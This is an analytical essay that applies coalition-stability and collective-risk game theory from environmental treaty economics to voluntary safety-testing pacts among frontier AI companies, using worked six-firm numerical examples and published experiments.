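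Other economists assume that a single departure breaks up the whole agreement. A firm that left the six would then get 0, so full cooperation would be stable even if each test were worth only 3. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts this "grand stable coalition" thesis with the "small stable coalitions" thesis of Barrett and of Carraro and Siniscalco. The two camps disagree about whether the remaining members would stop cooperating. In the six-firm example, the other five would each give up a payoff of 5 by stopping, so the threat isn't credible unless they have bound themselves in advance. Finus adds that an approach predicting full cooperation does little to explain why real treaties have so few members.

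### Payments and unequal firms

The four members could pay a fifth firm to join. The fifth firm would get 5 as a member and 12 outside, so it would need a payment of 7. Its test is worth 3 to each of the four, or 12 in all, so they can afford to pay. But each of them would then have 3.25, and could get 12 by leaving. This is why Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can bring in more countries, possibly all of them, only with some form of commitment. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett likewise argues that payments alone have almost no effect when an agreement depends on threats that its parties would actually carry out.

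Payments can achieve more when firms differ. Finus and McGinty compare the members' combined payoff with the sum of what each would get if it alone left. If the combined payoff is at least as large as that sum, the members can divide it so that nobody wants to leave. Six equal firms fail this test, because they get 48 together and each could get 15 by leaving, or 90 in all.

Suppose instead that one firm values each test at 9 and the other five value it at 1.8 each. Each test is still worth 18 in all, and a full pact still yields 48. If the first firm left, a test would be worth only 9 to the other five together, less than its cost, so they would stop testing and the first firm would get nothing. If one of the five left, the rest would continue and it would get 9. The amounts the six firms could get by leaving add up to 45, less than the full pact's 48, so the full pact can hold.

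The firm that values tests most must finance this. It gets 44 before any payments, while each of the five others gets 0.8 and needs at least 9 to join. Paying them 8.2 each leaves it with 3, compared with 0 without a pact. Without these payments, none of the five would join and no pact would form, which is worse than the four-member pact among equals.

Finus and McGinty conclude that a very uneven distribution of costs and benefits can help, and that a full coalition can sometimes hold even without payments if those with the most to gain have the lowest costs. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modeled two types of country that differ in how sensitive they are to pollution, and found that the differences did not make stable coalitions larger. The stable coalitions that existed were very small. Whether inequality among AI companies helps therefore depends partly on whether the ones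 that care most about testing can test cheaply or can pay the others to join.

### A demanding pact of few or a weak pact of many

Members can also attract others by asking less of them. In the ten-country example, each member counts the full benefit to the other members when deciding how much pollution to remove. Suppose members agree to count only a fraction *g* of that benefit. The condition for internal stability then becomes *m* ≤ 1 + 2/*g*. If *g* is 1, the limit is three, as before. If *g* is 2/9, all ten countries can join.

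In this weaker pact, each of the ten countries removes 120 units, as much as each member of the pact of three but far less than the 400 that would be best for all ten. The ten countries' total net benefit is 102,000, compared with 57,200 under the pact of three. Each further unit costs more to remove than the last, so lowering the target greatly reduces what a country could save by leaving.

Finus has argued for modest targets since *Modesty pays* (2004), and his 2008 survey reports simulations with twelve regions of the world. When members aimed for the best joint result and made no payments to one another, no coalition was stable. When they adopted the smallest cut any of them proposed, one stable coalition contained the European Union, China, India and a group of other countries. That coalition raised the estimated global benefit from $1,960 billion to $2,725 billion, compared with $6,031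 billion for full cooperation. Finus recommends drawing only qualitative conclusions from such models.

In the same simulations, several separate agreements among similar regions did better than one, provided that members could veto newcomers. Separate agreements may not help when there are many players, since VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* found that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements in that case. Six identical firms are too few to benefit from separate pacts, because each pact would need four members before its members tested anything.

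A broad agreement may also be less durable. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lasting agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones.

For AI, a weak pact might require a short test by each company's own staff, while a demanding one might require giving outside testers several weeks of access. The weak pact is useful only if the short test finds a reasonable share of the dangerous capabilities. If the short test costs half as much as the full test and provides half the benefit, the ratio of cost to benefit doesn't change and the pact still holds only four members. If the short test finds none of the dangerous capabilities, the pact achieves nothing even if every company joins.

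Proposed treaties between governments also vary in depth. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found some proposals to regulate models trained with more than 10²¹ computing operations and others that start at 10²⁵. The first threshold is ten thousand times lower and would cover many more developers.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The small number of frontier companies suits these models. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' model, a coalition's stability depends on how much one member's departure matters, and a departure matters more among six companies than among 200 countries. A pact of four of six companies would also cover most of the industry.

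It is harder to believe that the remaining members would stop testing when one left. Some may gain enough from their own tests, through sales and avoided lawsuits, to keep testing anyway. If three companies would test regardless, a fourth would get 9 by leaving and only 2 by staying. Companies known to be careful may therefore find it harder to keep others in a pact.

The assumption that members decide as a group is also doubtful for competing companies. Barrett warned in 1998 against applying his theory to firms without adjustment. Firms that are legally allowed to cooperate can sign a contract that courts will enforce, so their agreement doesn't have to be self-enforcing. Where the law forbids cooperation, firms may be unable to negotiate openly, and there is less reason to expect them to choose what is best for the group.

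Competition can make the stable pact larger, but it also raises the number of firms that must join before members gain. If each member loses 1 to every rival that doesn't test, as assumed earlier, a pact of four only breaks even. With a loss of 2, at least five firms must join for members to gain. A pact of five is then stable, and each member gains 3 while the one outsider gains 25.

The models also assume that firms know how much a test is worth. If the value is 3.4 rather than 3, three members are enough, and if it is 2.4, the pact needs five. A firm that wrongly thinks three members are enough may leave a pact of four, expecting the others to continue when they would stop.

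Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply a stability test directly to an AI agreement, though between two rival powers rather than several companies. Devices built into AI chips would verify that both powers were keeping to it. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and treat losing the race as no better than a disaster, with a value of 0. If *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* the probability that racing ends in disaster and *p* the probability that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no disaster, the agreement is stable when

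*W*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, a power gains by breaking the agreement only if *p* is above 0.74. If *d* rises to 0.2, *p* must be above 0.83. Greater danger makes this agreement more stable, whereas in Barrett's model higher stakes lead to smaller coalitions. With only two powers, neither can leave and rely on the remaining members to keep the world safe. Aarne and Petrie note that the model exaggerates stability in some cases, since a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. They also expect a power with a large lead to be harder to bring into the agreement, because it is more likely to win a race. They suggest that the weaker power could offer it concessions.

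## When members become numerous enough to bring others in

When four of the six firms form a self-enforcing pact, the other two do better by staying out. Supporters of a testing pact may still hope that the last firms will join once enough others have. The *tipping point* is the number of members above which each remaining outsider does better by joining. A pact has a tipping point only if joining becomes more attractive as membership grows.

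### Why competition alone creates no tipping point

Competition seems to have this effect, because a firm that tests loses less business when more of its rivals test too. But a firm that joins also gives up the business it was taking from members, and in the six-firm example these two losses always add up to 5.

More generally, let *x* be the business a member loses to each outsider, *N* the number of firms and *k* the number of other firms that have joined. A firm that joins loses *x*(*N* − 1 − *k*) to the remaining outsiders and gives up the *xk* that it was taking from members. Its total loss is *x*(*N* − 1), however many others have joined.

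Heal and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Tipping Climate Negotiations* that a climate agreement can have a tipping point, partly because a country that joins loses less competitiveness when more of its competitors have joined. They don't count what an outsider gains from each new member. Even if outsiders gained nothing, the last of the six firms would still lose 7 by joining, compared with 12 for the first. Outsiders may gain only some of the customers who leave a slower company, since others may buy from nobody.

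### A penalty that grows with membership

Something else has to make staying out worse for a firm as the pact grows. Customers could do this, because a hospital can insist on a tested model more easily when four suppliers test than when only one does. Engineers, insurers and journalists may also be harder on the last firm outside than on the first. For climate agreements, Heal and Kunreuther suggest tariffs on outsiders' goods and the influence outsiders lose by missing important negotiations. Legal penalties on outsiders would also make staying out less attractive.

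Suppose each member adds *s* to the cost of being an outsider. As before, a test costs *c* and is worth *b* to every firm. A firm that joins *k* others gets *b*(*k* + 1) − *c* − *x*(*N* − 1 − *k*), and a firm that stays out gets *bk* + *xk* − *sk*. The gain from joining is the difference:

*b* − *c* − *x*(*N* − 1) + *sk*

With *b* = 3, *c* = 10, *x* = 1, *N* = 6 and *s* = 5, this is 5*k* − 12.

| Other firms that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
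|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from joining** | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| **Payoff from staying out** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| **Gain from joining** | −12 | −7 | −2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |

A third firm would lose 2 by joining two existing members, but a fourth would gain 3 by joining three. The gain from joining is zero when the number of existing members, *k*, equals [*c* − *b* + *x*(*N* − 1)]/*s*, or 2.4, so three members are enough to bring in the rest.

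Competition raises the number of members needed. Without any competitive loss, two would be enough, and if *x* were 2, it would take four. The penalty also has to be large, because if *s* is below 2.4, the sixth firm stays out even when the other five have joined.

Members could also make joining more attractive by sharing the cost of developing tests. Suppose a test costs 10, including 6 for development, and members split the development cost equally. Each of six members then pays 5, instead of the 10 a lone tester would pay. This saving alone is too small to create a tipping point, but combined with a penalty of 5, it lowers the number of members needed from three to two.

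Sharing works less well if members hold back what they find. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that pool their systems for detecting money laundering. When competition is intense, banks understate the risks they see, and pooling can do worse than each bank working alone. In simulations on synthetic data, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible result, compared with 54% for no sharing and 87% for a scheme that rewarded banks for reports that later proved accurate. AI companies would have a similar reason to keep quiet about a flaw if reporting it created more work for them and gave a rival useful information.

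### Two equilibria and the cost of going first

The example now has two equilibria. If nobody joins, each firm gets 0, and a firm that joined alone would get −12. If everyone joins, each gets 8, and a firm that left would get −5 even if the others kept testing. Unlike the pact of four, the full pact therefore doesn't depend on a threat to stop testing. No number in between is stable. With three members, for example, each member would gain 2 by leaving and each outsider would gain 3 by joining.

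The full pact of six firms can also collapse if three leave, because the remaining three then prefer to leave as well. If only two leave, the other four still prefer to stay, and the two do better by returning.

To get from the first equilibrium to the second, three firms must join at once or some must accept a temporary loss. Suppose the payoffs in the table are monthly and one firm joins each month. The first firm loses 12, then 8, then 4, and its total first becomes positive in the eighth month. If three firms join together and the others follow a month later, each founder loses 4 and more than recovers it the next month.

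A patient firm might go first anyway. Once two firms are in, a third can see that joining will bring in the rest, so it may accept a temporary loss. The first two firms can foresee this. But this reasoning depends on each firm being confident that the others will follow. If the first firm thinks each of the next two is 70% likely to follow, it can expect only a 49% chance that the coalition will reach three members.

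Firms that decide simultaneously have to guess how many others will join. A firm that thinks every number from zero to five is equally likely gains 0.5 on average by joining. If *s* were 4 instead of 5, the firm would lose 2 on average by joining, so it would stay out, although the full pact would still be an equilibrium.

### Critical mass and tipping sets

Thomas Schelling's models of critical mass have the same structure. In the best-known one, people stay in a neighborhood only if enough others like them live there, so a few departures can lead to many more. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described each person's threshold, the number of others they must see doing something before they do it too. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) turned these ideas into games like the one above. It defines a *tipping set* as a group whose members can make switching the best choice for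 everyone else by switching themselves. In the six-firm example, any three firms are a tipping set.

In one game, each of ten players gets a payoff of 4 by staying out. A player who joins gets a payoff equal to the number of others who have joined. Once any five players have joined, the rest do better by joining too. If staying out gives only 0.5, one player is enough.

In another version, the players get different payoffs from staying out, with player *i* getting 0.91*i*. If player 10 joins, player 1 gains by following, since 1 is more than 0.91. Player 2 then gains by joining too, since 2 is more than 1.82, and so on up to player 9. Only player 10 can start this cascade. Heal and Kunreuther treat the outcome in which all ten join as an equilibrium, but by their own figures player 10 gets 9 inside and 9.1 outside, so it would rather not join. A testing pact could have the same problem if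 its supporters need the company with the most to gain from staying out.

Under some simplifying assumptions about symmetry, the smallest tipping set contains the players whose choices affect the others most. Suppose one AI company is so prominent that its membership adds 10 to each outsider's penalty, while each other company's adds 5. That company and one other are enough to tip the rest, but without it the pact needs three members. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) argues that the smallest tipping set is also the cheapest to win over.

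Two environmental cases give this idea some support. Heal and Kunreuther describe how the United States, the first country to adopt unleaded petrol, found a substitute for lead and worked out how to modify engines. Japanese and European carmakers that exported to America had to make the new engines anyway, and Italian filling stations stocked the fuel for German tourists before Italy required it. The second case is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which 23 countries agreed to in 1987 and 196 had signed by August 2010. Du Pont, the largest producer, had developed a technology that made it profitable to give up these chemicals, and poor countries received compensation for the cost of replacing them.

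In both cases, early movers made the change cheaper for everyone else. An AI company could do something similar by publishing its test methods. But in the six-firm example, cheaper tests would not be enough if testing still delayed a release. Even if the test were free, a firm that joined alone would get 3 − 5 = −2.

A pact that reaches its tipping point can also leave its members worse off. Suppose each test is worth only 1.5 to each firm. With all six testing, each gets 9 − 10 = −1, which is worse than with no pact. Three members are still enough to bring in the rest, because the last firm left outside would get −12.5. The economist Avinash Dixit calls this entrapment. The public might still gain from such a pact, but companies that foresaw the result would have good reason to oppose its first members.

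### Interdependent security

The value of a test is fixed in the formula, but in practice it may rise with membership. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied firms whose protection depends in this way on what others do. When the firms are identical, there are two equilibria over a wide range of costs and risks, one in which all invest in protection and one in which none do.

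A firm's test protects it only if no other firm causes the disaster. Suppose a disaster can happen only once and costs each firm 50, and each untested model has a 30% chance of causing it. If *n* other firms don't test, a firm's test is worth 0.3 × 50 × 0.7ⁿ to it. That is 2.5 if none of the other five tests, 10.5 if four do and 15 if all five do. If testing costs 10 and causes no competitive loss, a firm gains by testing once four others do, even without a penalty on outsiders.

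This effect depends on each model posing a large risk. If that risk is 1% instead of 30%, the value of a test rises by only about 5% between the first firm and the last. A fixed *b* is then a good approximation, and a pact would need some other source of growing pressure to join.

### Ways to spare the first movers

A *minimum participation clause* keeps an agreement from taking effect until a given number of firms have signed, so a firm that signs is bound only if enough others do too. In the six-firm example, a clause that requires three firms means no firm has to test alone, but the three founders still lose 4 each until others join. If the clause requires four, each founder breaks even from the start, and the last two firms then gain by joining.

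A higher requirement protects the founders better but is harder to meet. Suppose each of the six firms has an independent 80% chance of being willing to sign.

| Signatures required | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of reaching that number** | 98% | 90% | 66% | 26% |
| **Founder's payoff with just that number** | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

If all six firms must sign before the agreement takes effect, any one of them can block it, including one that sees little risk in AI. Heal and Kunreuther describe this weakness in the United Nations climate talks, where 192 countries decided by consensus and major oil and coal producers could block agreement by withholding consent. Firms also have no duty to test until all six sign, so if nobody expects that to happen, a company can appear cooperative without having to test.

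A low requirement can also fail. If *s* is 3 instead of 5, each member of a four-firm pact would gain 3 by leaving, and the agreement would fall apart soon after taking effect. If there is no penalty at all, a clause that requires five firms gives the sixth a reason to free-ride. Bova and colleagues' windfall pledge avoids this by requiring every competitor to sign, but that gives each competitor a veto.

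*Assurance contracts* apply the same principle to money. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives the example of a filmmaker who needs $20,000. Supporters pay into a fund and get their money back if it doesn't reach that amount by a deadline. AI companies could pay for a shared testing centre this way. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed also paying contributors a bonus if the fund falls short, which gives even people who expect that outcome a reason to contribute. But somebody has to finance the bonus, and a refund wouldn't compensate a company that had already delayed a model.

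A refund also can't undo publicity. Cashman studies people who hold a controversial view but, fearing retaliation, would speak out only in a large enough group. In his example, one person has already signed an open letter. Of four others, one would sign if that brought the total to at least two names, another if it reached three, and the last two only if it reached five. In public, the first two join and the letter stalls at three, because neither of the remaining two will sign fourth. If an administrator collects their signatures privately and publishes them together, the letter reaches five.

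Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, calculates when this arrangement does better than signing openly. In a numerical example that rates conditions for forming a group from 0 to 1, people sign openly when conditions are above 0.643 and privately when they are above 0.618. The improvement is small, and it disappears if a larger group gives its members no extra protection or if the effort of signing outweighs the exposure it avoids.

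Cashman identifies several ways private signing can fail. A higher publication threshold protects signers better, but it makes success less likely while each signer still bears the burden of signing. In a very large group, one extra signature can't trigger publication, so undecided people sign only if a committed first group could, in good conditions, reach the threshold without them. This problem should matter less with six firms, where one signature can be decisive. The administrator may also leak the names, and the more harm a leak would do, the more signers need to trust the administrator.

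Signers may also withdraw as soon as the list appears. If three committed members are enough to bring in the rest but one signer might back out, the threshold has to be four. If three might back out, it has to be six, which restores the veto.

These results concern individuals, and a company's situation is only partly similar. A laboratory might be willing to slow down with its rivals but not want investors or customers to know. Private signatures would help with that, but they wouldn't reduce the cost of testing once the pact took effect. Secrecy is also harder in a small industry. If a pact that requires five of six firms fails, each firm that signed knows that at least two of its rivals didn't sign.

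### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one leading company can get others to adopt safer practices without a pact, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt a careful company's published safety techniques, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff and customers. In the formula, this means that a single member imposes a penalty on every outsider.

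His main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few have done so, "other companies become much more interested in X" almost every time. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs among customers and in the media. According to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, he also described the practice in 2024, saying that after five such messages the other company "gets really sick of it".

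This account names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The evidence that engineers move to Anthropic is better. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the venture capital firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire's researchers attributed some of this to Anthropic being a fashionable start-up. The figures also don't show that rivals changed their safety practices in response to losing engineers.

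The recruits' stated reasons may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests that candidates may cite a safety practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. Rivals might still respond to what they believe, but the pressure would weaken once they learned that the stated reasons were false. It would also weaken if recruits came mainly for the pay. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* described a report that Amodei had privately worried about this as Anthropic grew.

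Even if the recruits are sincere, this pressure is more likely to spread cheap practices than expensive ones. If a single leader imposes a penalty of 5, a rival adopts a practice that costs 6 and loses it no business, because 3 − 6 + 5 = 2. It rejects the full test, which costs 10 and loses it 5 in business, because 3 − 10 − 5 + 5 = −7. Companies may therefore copy one another's safety reports and still refuse to delay a model.

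The main objection is that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so speeds up the AI race. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws others into both the race to the top and the AI race, which isn't worthwhile if its safety practices are inadequate, as he believes they are. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

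As a rough illustration, suppose a faster race doubles the competitive loss *x* from 1 to 2. Under the formula, the number of members needed to bring in the rest then rises from three to four. To keep it at three, each member would have to add at least 5.7 to an outsider's penalty, instead of the 4 that was enough before. The effect of a leader like Anthropic therefore depends on whether it adds more to the pressure on outsiders or to the competitive loss, and neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz measures either effect.

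A leader can also reduce the pressure on rivals to follow it by lowering its own standards, since they have less need to match a practice it has given up. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine actions over the previous year that he said had undermined Anthropic's safety commitments, as Sukheja reports.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on its own. It added six weeks of calibration for each new model before training on large datasets, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks could use up a substantial part of a lead. The measure runs until January, when Anthropic will review it and may extend it. The time limit caps what the company can lose by moving first, but it also lets rivals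 wait for the delay to end.

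## Agreements that prevent harm only above a participation threshold

In the basic six-firm example, each test is worth the same however many other firms test. With some dangers, though, testing prevents the harm only if enough firms take part. The number needed is the *participation threshold*. It depends on the danger, so members may not know it and can't choose it as they would the threshold in a minimum participation clause.

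### The collective-risk game

Researchers study such dangers with the *collective-risk game*, in which group members risk losing the money they keep unless their contributions reach a set total. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) ran it with groups of six people in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, gives the rules. Each player received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

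Most groups missed the target, and even when the risk was 90%, only about half reached it. Some of these failures made sense. If everyone pays a fair share, each player keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each can expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Only the 90% risk gave groups a clear reason to reach the target.

Players may wait for others to contribute first. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites simulations of this game in which players who always contribute a fair share lose out to players who hold back early and make up for it later. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people and found that even minimal communication improved results.

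### LaCroix and Mohseni's model

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) apply the game to voluntary agreements on AI safety and ethics. They cite a survey that found at least 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, 88% of them released since 2016. They then ask when people would follow such principles if nobody enforced them. The players in their five-parameter model are AI researchers, grouped into units such as laboratories and university departments. Each player either cooperates by following the agreed norm or defects by ignoring it.

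| Parameter | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | *N* | 6 |
| Probability of harm if cooperation fails | *r* | 0.8 |
| Size of the loss, as a share of a player's endowment | *m* | 0.5 |
| Cost of cooperating, as a share of the endowment | *c* | 0.1 |
| Critical share of cooperators | *p*\* | 2/3, or four of six |

The probability and the loss are as players perceive them, which may differ from the true values. With the endowment set to 1, a cooperator gets 1 − *c* when its group has enough cooperators and 1 − *rm* − *c* on average when it doesn't. A defector avoids the cost *c*, so it gets 1 in the first case and 1 − *rm* on average in the second.

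| | Four or more cooperate | Fewer than four cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Defector** | 1 | 0.6 |

Within any one group, a defector gets a payoff 0.1 higher than a cooperator. A player can still do better by cooperating, because that choice may decide whether the group reaches four cooperators.

### When cooperation spreads

In evolutionary game theory, players copy strategies that have high payoffs, so they don't have to work out their best choice. *Replicator dynamics* describe this process in a very large population. A strategy becomes more common if its payoff is above the average and rarer if it is below, and the change is faster when the difference is larger.

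Suppose a share *x* of the population cooperates and players form groups of six at random. A player's choice changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other five cooperate. There are ten ways to pick those three, so the probability is 10*x*³(1 − *x*)². Being the deciding player is worth *rm* = 0.4 and cooperating costs 0.1, so cooperation spreads when

10*x*³(1 − *x*)² × 0.4 > 0.1

| Share who cooperate | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
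|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of being the deciding player** | 5% | 23% | 31% | 35% | 31% | 20% | 7% |
| **Average gain from cooperating** | −0.080 | −0.008 | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.023 | −0.018 | −0.071 |

If fewer than about 42% of players cooperate at the start, most groups are too far short of four cooperators for one more to matter, and cooperation dies out. Above 42%, cooperation spreads until it reaches about 76%, at which point about 85% of groups meet the threshold. Beyond 76%, so many groups already have enough cooperators that defecting has a higher payoff.

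So a firm in this position contributes when it is likely enough to be decisive. Members of the earlier four-member pact stayed in for the same reason, but each of them was certain to be decisive, while a firm here has at most a 35% chance.

LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations use 100 players who copy one another and sometimes switch strategies at random, so the population can drift from one stable state to the other. Their appendix also multiplies each strategy's average payoff by its share of the population, which favours the more common strategy. The calculations here use the ordinary average per player.

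### Cost, risk and the number of members needed

LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is more likely when it costs less and when players think failure would be worse. In the example, if the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.14, cooperation dies out from any starting point, because a player's chance of being decisive is at most about 35%, which is worth only 0.138. They also warn against combining many proposals in one agreement, since a player must then be willing and able to follow all of them.

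In the model, only the probability of loss multiplied by its size matters. An 80% chance of losing half the endowment has the same effect as a 40% chance of losing all of it. If players come to believe that the probability is 50% instead of 80%, cooperation dies out no matter how many cooperate at first. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore want accurate estimates of the danger, and they suggest that overstating it may do less harm than understating it. But overstating it is risky for anyone who wants companies to stay in a pact, because a firm that discovers the exaggeration may distrust the next warning.

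Other models let the risk vary. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), risk and cost change with the level of cooperation. Universal free-riding is always a possible outcome, and whether players escape it depends on the initial level of cooperation as well as on cost and risk. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) adds players who incur a cost to observe the risk and adapt their behavior to it. These players spread when that cost is low, which is an argument for making evidence about dangerous AI models easy for rival firms to obtain.

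The effect of the participation threshold is less simple. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that cooperation is more likely to succeed when a smaller share of players must take part. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives these results for groups of six.

| Cooperators needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation dies out below** | – | 7% | 24% | 42% | 59% | 76% |
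| **Cooperation settles near** | 24% | 41% | 58% | 76% | 93% | 100% |

A low threshold makes cooperation easier to start but lets more players free-ride once it is established. If an agreement among six players needs all six to cooperate, each player is decisive when the other five cooperate, so nobody gains by defecting.

### Why small groups do better

The most surprising result is how much group size matters. In a large group, one player's choice rarely decides the outcome, much like one vote in a large election. The next table keeps the critical share at two thirds and varies only group size.

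| Group size | Cooperators needed | Highest chance of being decisive | Cooperation dies out below | Cooperation settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 4 | 35% | 42% | 76% |
| 12 | 8 | 24% | Any level | – |

LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend agreements within small, independent groups, such as single laboratories or professional organisations, instead of one set of principles for everyone. People elsewhere would see these groups succeed and copy them. They suggest that UNESCO, which was then drafting a recommendation on AI ethics for its 193 member states, set a common framework and let each state fill in the details.

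They add that participation should be voluntary, because people inclined to cooperate can then join one another and are more likely to succeed. This is an inference, since players in their simulations can't choose their group. It is reasonable if a group's failure hurts only its own members, because four cooperators who find one another will then visibly do better than a group of defectors.

### When one failure reaches everyone

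The advice is harder to apply to frontier AI. In the model, a group that fails bears its own loss and the others carry on, but a disaster at one AI company could harm all AI companies, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two rival firms.

Suppose six firms are divided into two groups of three, each of which needs two cooperators. If harm stays within the group that fails, cooperation spreads once 15% of firms cooperate. If a failure in either group instead exposes all six firms to the same expected loss of 0.4, a firm is decisive only when exactly one of its two partners cooperates and the other group succeeds. This has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *x*²(3 − 2*x*), and cooperation spreads only once more than 50% of firms cooperate. The threshold is slightly lower, at 42%, for a single group of six that needs any four cooperators, so splitting the industry makes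 cooperation harder to start here.

Copying successful players also stops sustaining cooperation. In the model, cooperators can do better on average because they are more often in groups that avoid the harm. But when a disaster hits all six firms alike, firms that don't test suffer the same loss as those that do, and are always 0.1 ahead. If four firms test and one stops because it copies its more profitable rivals, the group will fall below the threshold and that firm's payoff will drop from 0.9 to 0.6. Cooperation then depends on firms foreseeing the effect of their own choice.

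A handful of large companies may be able to do that. They know who their rivals are and can see who has joined, whereas players in the model meet at random. Suppose six firms know that four of them must test. A firm that sees exactly three others testing then knows that its own choice is decisive. The frontier industry therefore already has the main advantage of a small group, and dividing it further would add little.

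Starting small may still suit other tasks. Mengesha recommends beginning with domestic, bilateral and sector-specific arrangements in which laboratories, infrastructure operators and regulators tell one another in advance how they would respond to an AI accident. Two laboratories can gain from such an exchange even if the other four stay out. Some experimental evidence also supports small units. The political economist Elinor Ostrom favoured many centres of decision over a single one. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared nine people playing the collective-risk game as one group with nine people split into three subgroups of three, with a target of €180.

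### When nobody knows where the threshold is

So far the players have known how many cooperators they need. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this number. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

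In one version, the students knew they needed 150 chips, so a fair share was 15 each, ten cheap and five expensive. If everyone else bought 15, a student who skipped the five expensive ones would save less than €5 and lose €15. Eight of ten groups reached the target, and in each of the other two, a single student gave much less than promised. In a second version, the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups reached the target.

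In the third version, the threshold was drawn at the end from 100 to 200, with each number equally likely. An expensive chip then lowered the chance of the €15 loss by only one percentage point. Counting the €0.05 payment, the chip was worth €2 to the whole group but only €0.20 to the buyer, who paid €1 for it, so the students were in a prisoner's dilemma. Average purchases fell to 77 chips, from 151 with a known threshold. A fourth version made both the threshold and the loss uncertain. Across the third and fourth versions, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it.

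Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty such a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies within a range of *w* chips, skipping an expensive chip saves €0.95 net but raises the expected loss by €15/*w*, so buying it pays only if *w* is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. They compared five ranges, with ten groups for each.

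| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. With the range of 10, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment and appear to come from the same sessions, so only the three rows between them add new evidence.

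These students each made one decision, while real companies can respond to what others have done. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Some groups knew they had to collect $120. Others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

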